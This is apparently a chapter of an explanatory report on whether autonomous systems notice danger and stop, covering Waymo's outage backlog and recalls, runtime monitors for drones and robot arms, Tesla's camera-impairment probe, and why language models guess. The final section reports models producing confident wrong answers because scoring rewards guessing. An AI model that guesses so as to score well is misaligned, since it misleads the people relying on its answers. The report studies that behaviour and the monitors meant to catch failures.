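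According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many signals out at once, requests for confirmation surged and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for replies that they added to the congestion.

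Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the delays, but an example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20, so cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises requests to 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait five minutes for a reply.

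The trouble came from many cars requesting confirmation at once for the same reason, though each request may have been sensible on its own. Lehman and colleagues warned that copies of one policy could all fail together in unusual weather, and copies can also overload a shared fallback by all using it at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and found that they worked well in smaller power cuts.

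As the power cut went on, the city urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic or blocking emergency vehicles. This fallback covered the whole fleet and relied on people who knew what was happening across the city.

Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, because a known power cut explains the dark signal and gives the car less reason to ask for confirmation. But if the cars ask less often, remote staff will catch fewer of their mistakes. Waymo does not report how many of the 7,000 crossings needed confirmation, so the total does not show how well the cars would have managed without it.

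The two San Francisco cases seem to call for opposite changes, since the Cruise car should have waited for help and many of the Waymo cars waited too long. The cases differ in how much harm waiting does. Moving the Cruise car could badly injure the woman trapped underneath, while a few seconds' delay would have inconvenienced other drivers very little. At a dark traffic signal, waiting has little benefit if the car can already handle the crossing, and a car stopped in the intersection obstructs everyone else. Either fixed rule, always stopping to ask or always getting out of the way, would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

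Most runtime checks for driving do not cover this kind of obstruction. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they focus on local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its trip, which could catch some decisions that would leave a car stranded. But a check on a single car could not have predicted the queue for Waymo's remote staff. To find that problem before a real power cut, testers would have to simulate the whole fleet, the remote staff and a citywide traffic-light outage together.

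## Can general-purpose AI models judge whether something unfamiliar is dangerous?

A plastic bag blowing across the road and a police car beside a half-closed lane can get the same unfamiliarity score, although only the police car is a reason to stop. Telling them apart requires information about bags and police cars that a vehicle's own driving records may not contain. A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on very broad data, may provide it. For example, a delivery drone's records may include no burning buildings, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about fires and could infer that a burning rooftop is a bad place to land.

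Engineers can therefore use the drone's own records to determine what is normal for it, and use the general model to judge whatever falls outside those records.

### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with a system called AESOP. A fast detector compares each observation with stored experience. If it finds nothing similar, it raises an alarm, and a slow language model decides whether the robot should carry on or take one of several fallbacks. While the model decides, the planner ensures that the robot can still carry out any of those fallbacks.

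The detector mostly works on words. Object-recognition software turns the camera image into a short description, such as "icy helipad". A small language model then converts the description into a list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest score for a new embedding *e* compares it with every stored embedding *e*ᵢ:

*s*(*e*) = −maxᵢ (*e* · *e*ᵢ) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*e*ᵢ‖)

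The software finds the most similar past experience, and the less similar it is, the higher the score. A best match of 0.97 scores −0.97, and a best match of 0.80 scores −0.80. With a threshold of −0.90, only the second raises an alarm. The researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary observations would not raise an alarm.

In a test on written scenes for an imaginary air taxi, a detector using a small language model (110 million parameters) separated ordinary scenes from unusual ones with 93% accuracy. GPT-4 reached 86% when it wrote out its reasoning first and 75% when it answered at once. Unlike GPT-4, the small model had a record of what the air taxi normally encounters. That record has to be broad, because the detector needs many normal examples to tell an unusual scene, such as "swarming flock of birds", from a normal one with a similar meaning, such as "flying bird".

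After noticing something unusual, the language model must decide whether it is dangerous, for example by telling a fighter jet from an airliner on a known flight path. The large models did this much better than a small one.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies treated as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
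| GPT-3.5, written reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

A second opinion of this quality would remove many false alarms. On an ordinary road, as few as 1 in 500 of a detector's alarms may be correct. If a model with GPT-4's better rates reviewed every alarm, and every unfamiliar image were dangerous, about 1 in 60 of the remaining alarms would be correct. The true figure might be higher, because an ordinary road should be easier to dismiss than a harmless oddity. But a detector that checks ten images a second with a 5% false alarm rate would still send the model a new case every two seconds on average, and the car would spend much of its time waiting for answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest letting the detector learn from each case judged harmless, so that the same oddity does not trigger it twice.

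### Keeping the escape routes open

A robot that keeps flying while it waits for an answer may lose the chance to use a fallback. AESOP's planner therefore calculates several paths at once, one to the goal and one to each available safe zone, such as a field or a car park.

The planning constraint has three parts. Every escape path must reach its zone within a fixed period without breaking any limit. All the escape paths must be identical until the latest moment at which the language model could answer. The path to the goal must share their first step, so that the robot can switch to them at any time. When the alarm comes, the robot starts along the shared part and can still reach whichever zone the language model picks. In Simplex terms, the robot stays inside the recovery region of every available zone.

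Nobody programmed the drone to slow down after an alarm. It slows because a slower drone can keep more zones within reach.

The same arithmetic applies to a car that is travelling at 30 metres per second when it detects a row of cones 150 metres ahead. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop. If an answer takes 1.5 seconds, the car can hold its speed for those 45 metres and still have room to stop. If the answer takes 4.3 seconds, holding speed would use up 129 metres and leave only 21, so the car would have to slow down while it waited. If it slowed at 3 metres per second squared, it would be 49 metres from the cones when the answer came and would need 24 metres to stop.

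Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen zone in time if the escape paths exist at the start and the language model's answer arrives within the assumed limit. They also simulated 500 flights in which something dangerous appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen zone in all 500. A planner that kept escape paths ready but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for an escape path only after getting the answer succeeded in 15%. The results show how much it matters to plan for the delay, but they don't measure how well the language model chose, because a flight counted as a success if the drone reached any zone the model picked.

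The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the researchers timed real queries from the drone's onboard computer, GPT-4 with written reasoning took 18.88 seconds on average, more than four times the simulated planner's 4-second horizon. The version that judged danger best was therefore much too slow for the guarantee to hold as simulated, and the car approaching the cones would have to stop on the freeway to wait for an answer.

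For flights with a real drone, the researchers used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average to answer. They timed 500 queries and set a time limit of 4.3 seconds, which 95% of the answers met. They kept the drone below 1 metre per second. The drone diverted to a second landing box when another drone was on the first, and to a holding area when both were occupied. It slowed down when there was an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor, but the language model classified the keyboard as harmless and the drone landed. Every answer arrived within the limit in these flights. In longer use, about one in 20 might arrive late, and Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the drone should do then.

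### Reasoning before the alarm

Another way to deal with the delay is to do the slow reasoning in advance, as FORTRESS does, a system Ganai, Sinha and colleagues built in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025). Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS doesn't need engineers to mark the safe zones by hand.

While the drone flies normally, a vision-language model (one that accepts both images and text) looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". This takes about 6 seconds. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list kinds of danger that might arise in the area, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". The software stores both the places and the dangers.

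It then sets a threshold for each danger using descriptions of scenes known to be safe. A spot counts as dangerous if the description of its surroundings is closer in meaning to a listed danger than almost all the safe descriptions are. For example, a person and a ladder may each be harmless, but "person on a ladder" is close in meaning to "Worker Injury". After an alarm, this check takes about 0.01 seconds. A planner then takes 1.3 seconds to look for a route whose most dangerous point is as safe as possible.

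In simulated landings on city roofs, FORTRESS found a safe plan more than 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, every roof had something dangerous on it. A planner based on AESOP checked only for collisions and chose routes close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. A third planner kept its distance from every object, including harmless ones, and often found no route.

Ganai and colleagues conclude that the prepared check is also more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot, but this depends on which embedding model does the checking. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous scenes caught and the share of safe scenes passed, so guessing scores 50%. A model from Voyage AI scored 97% on written scenes for a boat, but only 73% on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. Qwen2 scored 72% on the boat scenes and 90% on the robot data.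 Asking OpenAI's o3-mini directly scored 87% on the robot data, better than two of the three prepared checks, but took about 3 seconds. Engineers would have to choose the embedding model before knowing which dangers the robot will meet.

FORTRESS also suits drones better than cars. Its fallback destinations are stationary, whereas a car may need to merge into moving traffic. A drone can hover during the 1.3 seconds that planning takes, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 39 metres in that time.

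### Watching a robot arm at work

Much of the later research concerns robots that handle objects. Their controllers, called policies, are often foundation models themselves, adapted to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes Sentinel, a monitor for such robots that Agia and colleagues first published in 2024.

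Sentinel checks for two kinds of failure, erratic behaviour and lack of progress. The robot's control policy typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep changing, which a quick statistical comparison can detect, the robot is behaving erratically and may hit something. A robot can also plan consistently but make no progress, for instance by stalling. To detect this, a vision-language model analyses video of the robot and answers questions about its progress. This check can take longer because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency. Together, the two checks detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tests. That figure doesn't include false alarms on successful runs. The engineers also needed recordings of the robot succeeding to set Sentinel up.

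Later tests of Sentinel's parts on other robots gave weaker results. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tried the consistency check alone on three newer policies. Its balanced accuracy was between 49% and 62% on tasks held out from training. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, gave Sentinel's video questions to GPT-4o and tested it on real-robot data. GPT-4o was right 66% to 80% of the time about whether a robot had completed a step, no better than without the questions.

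Pacaud and colleagues trained their own vision-language model on about 31,000 examples, many of them artificial failures. For example, to imitate a robot that had achieved nothing, they replaced the picture taken after a movement with the one taken before it. The trained model judged 77% to 86% of steps correctly on the same three real-robot tests, though on one of them it only equalled GPT-4o.

The monitor that Park and colleagues published in May 2026 uses the internal features of the robot's own policy, rather than a vision-language model as a judge. Such a monitor is hard to train because most of a failed run looks normal, and the recordings are labelled only by whether the whole run succeeded. Their method therefore trains the monitor to give at least one moment in each failed run a higher score than any moment in a successful one. In failed runs, it also pushes scores down before the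 sharpest rise and up after it.

In a simulated test, this monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 84% and took a thousandth of a second per step. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters reached 71% and took 2.3 seconds. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the larger model, because the researchers counted a run as failed if the model judged even one frame a failure, so one mistake in a long video caused a false alarm. On a real robot arm, the small monitor scored 91% and 97% on two sets of unfamiliar tasks.

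*OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) returns to general knowledge, but in a more structured form. A language model first writes general rules from descriptions of other tasks. Each rule sets out when it applies, what would break it and what would be a legitimate exception. For instance, the rule about dropping things applies while the robot is carrying an object, and the robot breaks it if the object falls before a proper release. During the task, a fast model called Jev looks at recent images and gives probabilities for fixed answers such as "violation", "normal" or "uncertain". The software waits for repeated evidence before raising an alarm, since an unfinished task often just means that the robot is still working.

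On one set of real-robot recordings, Jev alone caught 8% of failures, while the full system, with the rules and the waiting, caught 75%. But the full system also raised false alarms on 33% of the successful runs in that set. On another real robot, the false-alarm rate was 60%, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would have abandoned most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested whether the alarms help a robot recover.

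Their tests also show that delay was still a problem for large models in late 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol replaced Jev, a typical answer took 9 seconds instead of a third of a second. False alarms fell from 33% to 13%, though GPT-6.1 Sol caught somewhat fewer failures. The percentages imply that the set contained only 15 successful runs, so the difference in false alarms is three runs.

These monitors for robot arms all check whether a task is going wrong, which is related to danger but different from it. Dropping a pen is a harmless failure, but a robot can also carry out its plan exactly and create a danger, for instance by putting a metal bowl in a microwave. The evidence that general-purpose models can judge danger still comes mainly from written scenes, simulations and a few demonstrations.

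### Turning images into words

A language model can judge a scene only from the description it is given. Sinha and colleagues measured how much this matters in simulated driving scenes based on real failures of driverless cars. One scene contained a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, and another a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. Their better text-based detector was 94% accurate when the objects were described correctly, but only 70% accurate when the descriptions came from object-recognition software. The software had learned from photographs, and it often described an ordinary stop sign in the simulator as "an image of a stop sign", which made ordinary signs sound like the one on the billboard.

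Some of this loss is specific to simulation, and better recognition software should reduce it. As another remedy, the researchers tried comparing images directly instead of text descriptions, using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Its balanced accuracy was 90%. But when they removed the routes with anomalies from its stored experience, its false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because it treated slightly different streets as strange. The text-based detector's false alarms rose only from 5% to 19%, since descriptions leave out most of the visual differences between streets.

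Leaving out details is a disadvantage at the half-closed lane, where the arrangement of the objects matters most. The list "cones, police car, lane line" could describe ordinary roadworks. The description would have to mention that the row of cones stops halfway across the lane, and something would have to prompt the recognition software to include that detail.

### Blind spots in common

A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the controller. Suppose a controller mishandles 1 scene in 100 and its monitor misses 11% of dangerous scenes. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail about once in 900 scenes. If the monitor misses half of the scenes that the controller mishandles, both fail once in 200.

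A robot's policy and its monitor may make some of the same mistakes. Both may come from models trained on much the same internet data, and so share misconceptions. They may also depend on the same object-recognition software. If the monitor relies on the policy's internal features, and those features are identical for a metal bowl and a plastic one, the monitor can't tell the bowls apart either.

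The results from robot arms are fairly reassuring on this point. The catch rates already reflect any blind spots the monitors share with the policy, because the researchers counted only runs in which the policy failed. The success of the monitor that reads internal features suggests that these features often show signs of trouble even while the policy's movements continue unchanged. AESOP's 89% is less informative here because it comes from written scenes, with no controller whose mistakes could overlap with the language model's.

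### Dangers that somebody has imagined

Researchers, or models working from their prompts, also thought up the dangers in most of these tests. Burning rooftops and leaking bleach bottles do not appear in the robot's records, but people have long written about fire and bleach. Success on such scenes shows that a general model can supply common knowledge that the robot lacks. It is weaker evidence that a model can recognise dangers nobody has described, which are the kind that the argument about Knightian uncertainty concerns.

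Ganai and colleagues reply, in effect, that few dangers are new in every respect. Details vary endlessly, but most dangerous scenes fall into a limited number of general kinds, which a model can list. When they asked Llama 4 Scout for 50 dangers to a drone over a city, its list included insect swarms, toxic gas and riots. Longer lists generally made the check more accurate without causing large numbers of false alarms. This is a good reply for physical harm, because a machine that keeps away from heat, people and moving vehicles will avoid many accidents whose causes it doesn't understand.

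The 2026 robot monitors were tested on tasks that were new to them, but the failures, such as dropped and toppled objects, were of familiar kinds. Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers check a model before its release. Those testers could set a harder test by using incidents that happened after the general model's training ended.

General categories of danger are also too broad for some decisions. The same list of 50 includes "Road Construction". That entry would give a car a reason to slow down at every work zone, including the half-closed lane, but would not help it work out whether the lane was open.

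## What has the road record of driverless cars shown?

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Most of the details come from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, when they find a safety defect. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the car may drive. Waymo's reports are its own account of its failures, but in them it often states what the software did wrong.

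### School buses and a flooded road

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release in August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software had a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses, and after the release it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved it on. The cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, so the failure was one of judgement. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

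The first recall of 2026 followed a flood. Quartz (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane during extreme weather in San Antonio on 20 April. The road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed but did not stop after its software detected water that it might not be able to cross.

In this case, the software would have passed a test of whether it could notice floodwater. It failed later, either in judging how serious the water was or in choosing how to respond. Waymo's description of the defect, that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop", fits both explanations. People make the same mistake, as most of the drivers filmed at the flooded road in Nowra did.

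On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It used weather information and changes to the cars' maps, and applied the limits to all 3,791 cars in the recall. The limits narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive. The cars therefore have to assess water on the road less often, but they also avoid roads that turn out to be dry. NHTSA treated the limits as an interim measure and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

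### Thirteen entries into construction zones

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The first six incidents behind it happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

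Waymo gave two possible causes for the Bay Area entries. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second would be a failure of judgement, in which the software gave too much weight to another hazard, such as merging traffic, and too little to the closure.

A simplified example shows how either error can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a car is in a lane crowded with merging traffic, beside an empty lane behind a row of cones. Staying in the crowded lane carries a 2% chance of a collision, which counts as 100 points of harm, so the expected harm is 2 points. The software estimates a 10% chance that the empty lane is closed, and counts entering a closed lane as 10 points. The expected harm of entering is only 1 point, so the car drives between the cones.

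Either better recognition or better priorities would prevent this. If the software put the chance of a closure at 90%, the expected penalty for entering would be 9 points. If it still put the chance at 10% but the penalty for entering a closure were raised from 10 points to 50, the expected penalty would be 5 points. But changing the priorities helps only when the software has at least partly recognised the zone. If it had missed almost all the signs of a closure and put the chance at 1%, the expected penalty would be just 0.5 points, even with the penalty raised to 50.

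The start of one passenger's account fits the explanation about priorities. Elliot Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that near the merge the lanes were "kind of all merging". In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), he said the car tried to move into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo".

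Priorities alone don't explain the acceleration as easily. A car that had detected the zone and entered it only to avoid traffic should have driven slowly once inside. Speeding up suggests that the software classified the closed lane as an ordinary clear one. But a passenger can't see what the software calculated, and the seven cars may not all have gone wrong in the same way.

On Slade's ride, the car also failed to recover. Whatever the reason it drove through the cones, it could still have slowed or stopped on the other side, where there were lights, signs and a police car behind it. Waymo's update partly addressed this by making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

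### The freeway ban

Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every driverless car in the fleet had the update. But the recall documents list eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones.

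Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, which would be before the update. Rivers and Wilkins both describe the recall documents as placing the last three entries after the update.

The day after those entries, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. It had presumably detected the patrol cars, since it was steering around them, but its software may have treated them as slow traffic, which would make this another failure of judgement.

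In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. He did not know what it was and was "plenty confused", but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. This is close to a textbook case of risk judgement, because he responded safely before he understood what was happening. The account is one driver's memory, written down after he knew the right answer, but his response needed only the general knowledge that nobody should race past police cars swerving across a road with their lights on.

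On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market, according to Potter.

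Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and Wilkins gives "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gives 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing and was probably copied from it. One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

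The other recall covers intersections where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind it, in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If an officer tells a human driver to wait, the driver keeps waiting even when a lorry passes between them. Software that acts only on what its sensors currently detect would lose the instruction once the officer was out of view. If that is what happened, the car noticed and obeyed the signal but misjudged how long it applied. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness because it discarded its record of the woman's movements whenever it relabelled her. Waymo finished installing an update for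 hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Why the recalls did not prevent recurrence

Most of the June remedy depended on the car first detecting a construction zone. Only then could the car slow down inside the zone, respond better to emergency vehicles there and give the zone priority over other hazards. Better detection was therefore the most important part of the remedy, and also the hardest to get right because work zones differ so much from one another.

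Waymo's operational changes were meant to avoid this problem by identifying planned construction zones in advance. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that agencies doing roadworks already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. A car with this information could avoid a closure that its cameras would have missed. But crews sometimes start early or close a different lane from the one they announced, and traffic breaks and emergency closures are not scheduled days ahead.

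A repair is also difficult to test. Suppose updated software still mishandles 1 closure in 100. If engineers try it on 50 closures, it has a 61% chance of passing them all (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). They would need about 300 closures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and those closures would have to be as varied as the ones on real roads.

Miles driven without an incident are weak evidence too, because incidents come in clusters. In April and May, 12 of the 13 entries were for incidents on two days. Cars running the same software probably met the same closures and made the same mistake, which Lehman and colleagues warned could happen with copies of one policy. A fleet could drive safely for weeks until a crew set up a kind of closure the software mishandles, and then fail several times in one night.

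The school bus case also shows that a change to one part of the software can cause trouble in another. An existing feature that moved cars out of a bus's way began to misfire when engineers changed how the software made predictions. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars.

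The updates may have helped even though cars drove into closures again afterwards. The recall documents leave out the closures that cars handled correctly, so the share that cars drove into may have fallen. A regulator concerned with the safety of road workers could still reasonably want these entries to stop.

### Safer on average and worse in rare scenes

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. According to Rivers, the company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes.

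Because Waymo did the analysis itself, its choice of what to count as comparable matters a great deal. A fair comparison has to match the cities, types of road and times of day, since people crash more often in some conditions. It also has to allow for minor crashes that people never report, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Moderate errors of this kind would probably not reverse a gap as large as 82%.

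The figure is less informative about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about three in 270 million miles. With so few deaths, even a large difference between people and machines could be partly luck.

An average like this can also hide poor performance in unusual scenes. In the invented example below, one mile in 10,000 involves a rare scene, such as a half-closed lane. The last two columns give injury crashes per million miles.

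| Kind of driving | Share of miles | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 1 | 0.17 |
| Rare scenes | 0.01% | 10 | 100 |
| All driving | 100% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The driverless cars are ten times more dangerous than human drivers in the rare scenes, but they have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Over 270 million miles, they would have about 49 injury crashes, two or three of them in rare scenes, while human drivers would have about 270. On these numbers, replacing the human drivers would prevent more than 200 injury crashes.

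Incidents may not affect the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November, so none would count as an injury crash, however close a car came to a worker. Eleven entries are also too few to show that such entries are safe. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. That calculation treats the entries as independent, which overstates the evidence, since three of them happened on the same day.

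It is also uncertain whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding closed lanes. People drive into work zones too, sometimes fatally, and a fair comparison would need the rate at which they enter closed lanes by mistake. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed the rate at which human drivers illegally pass school buses. The June filing on construction zones contains no such comparison.

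Average performance and behaviour in rare scenes also matter to different people. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one has good reason to care mostly about the overall crash rate. Someone repairing a road behind a row of cones cares more about what a car does when it reaches the cones, because fewer crashes at ordinary junctions don't make that person safer. California's order reflects this difference, since it removed Waymo's cars from the roads where they kept entering work zones but still allowed them on city streets.

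### When the cameras can't see

A system can also fail to detect that its sensors are impaired. NHTSA is investigating whether this happens in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person watches the road. Unlike a driverless taxi, it relies on that person to take over when needed. The software includes a runtime monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, that is supposed to detect when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

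The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after identifying four crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. By then the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) and nine crashes, one of which was fatal.

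NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* frames the question as whether the system can detect the problem and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". These are separate abilities. In the crashes under review, the software either missed common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash" (NHTSA, quoted in Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*).

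A last-moment alert is of little use. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking, and another 75 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking, the driver needs the alert at least 4 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who is already watching can act sooner, but fog or glare that hinders the car's sensors may also make the obstacle hard for the driver to see.

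Impaired cameras are difficult to detect because an image with nothing in it can mean either that the road is empty or that fog is hiding whatever is there. Object-recognition software finds no pedestrian in either case, so the monitor has to measure how far the camera can see. It might check how far ahead the lane lines remain visible. If they normally show for 100 metres and now fade after 30, that is a reason to slow down even though the software has detected no obstacle.

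Tesla has worked on a better detector, but NHTSA's review suggests that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Another approach is to check the cameras against radar, which works through fog. If the radar detects something that the cameras miss, the car can treat the disagreement as a warning. Tesla began removing the forward radar from two of its models in 2021 and relying on cameras alone.

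The investigation now covers that choice. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, which cited Electrek (*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, 2026). One concerned an internal document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Investigators also asked about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the warning for impaired cameras from red to yellow and remove its sound. A quieter warning annoys drivers less when it is a false alarm, but a driver who isn't paying close attention is more likely to miss it. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

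Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles don't show how often the detector fails. The investigators selected cases that ended in a crash, so the count leaves out drives where the warning came in time and drives where the cameras were impaired but nothing was in the way. The number of crashes could also be higher, because NHTSA found that Tesla may be under-reporting them.

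## Do AI agents that work on computers stop when they should?

An AI agent that works on a computer is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, and it may take hundreds of actions in a row with little supervision. Stopping usually only delays its work, whereas a driverless car on a freeway can be in danger whether it moves or stops. To stop when it should, the agent therefore mostly needs to notice a reason to stop and act on it. For a language model that only answers questions, the equivalent of stopping is to reply "I don't know".

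### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge amount of text which statements are likely. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a person's correct birthday looks no more plausible than the 364 wrong ones. The researchers prove that a model will make some errors of this kind even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

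Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests of language models discourage this. They typically give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, then

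expected score of guessing = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 90%. This is Chow's rule for abstaining, written as exam marks.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the second model scores higher, 76 points to 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, its 24 mistakes reduce its score to 52, below the first model's 70.

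Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for made-up answers will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing, so they want developers to change how the main tests are scored. They show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes, since developers can also train models for things these tests do not measure.

### Questions that have no answer

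*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model is asked how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. Others contain a false assumption, concern events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer. The researchers also deleted necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. A model passed if it declined to answer, expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing.

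The results varied greatly between datasets. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but on one set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Model size made little difference, even between the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

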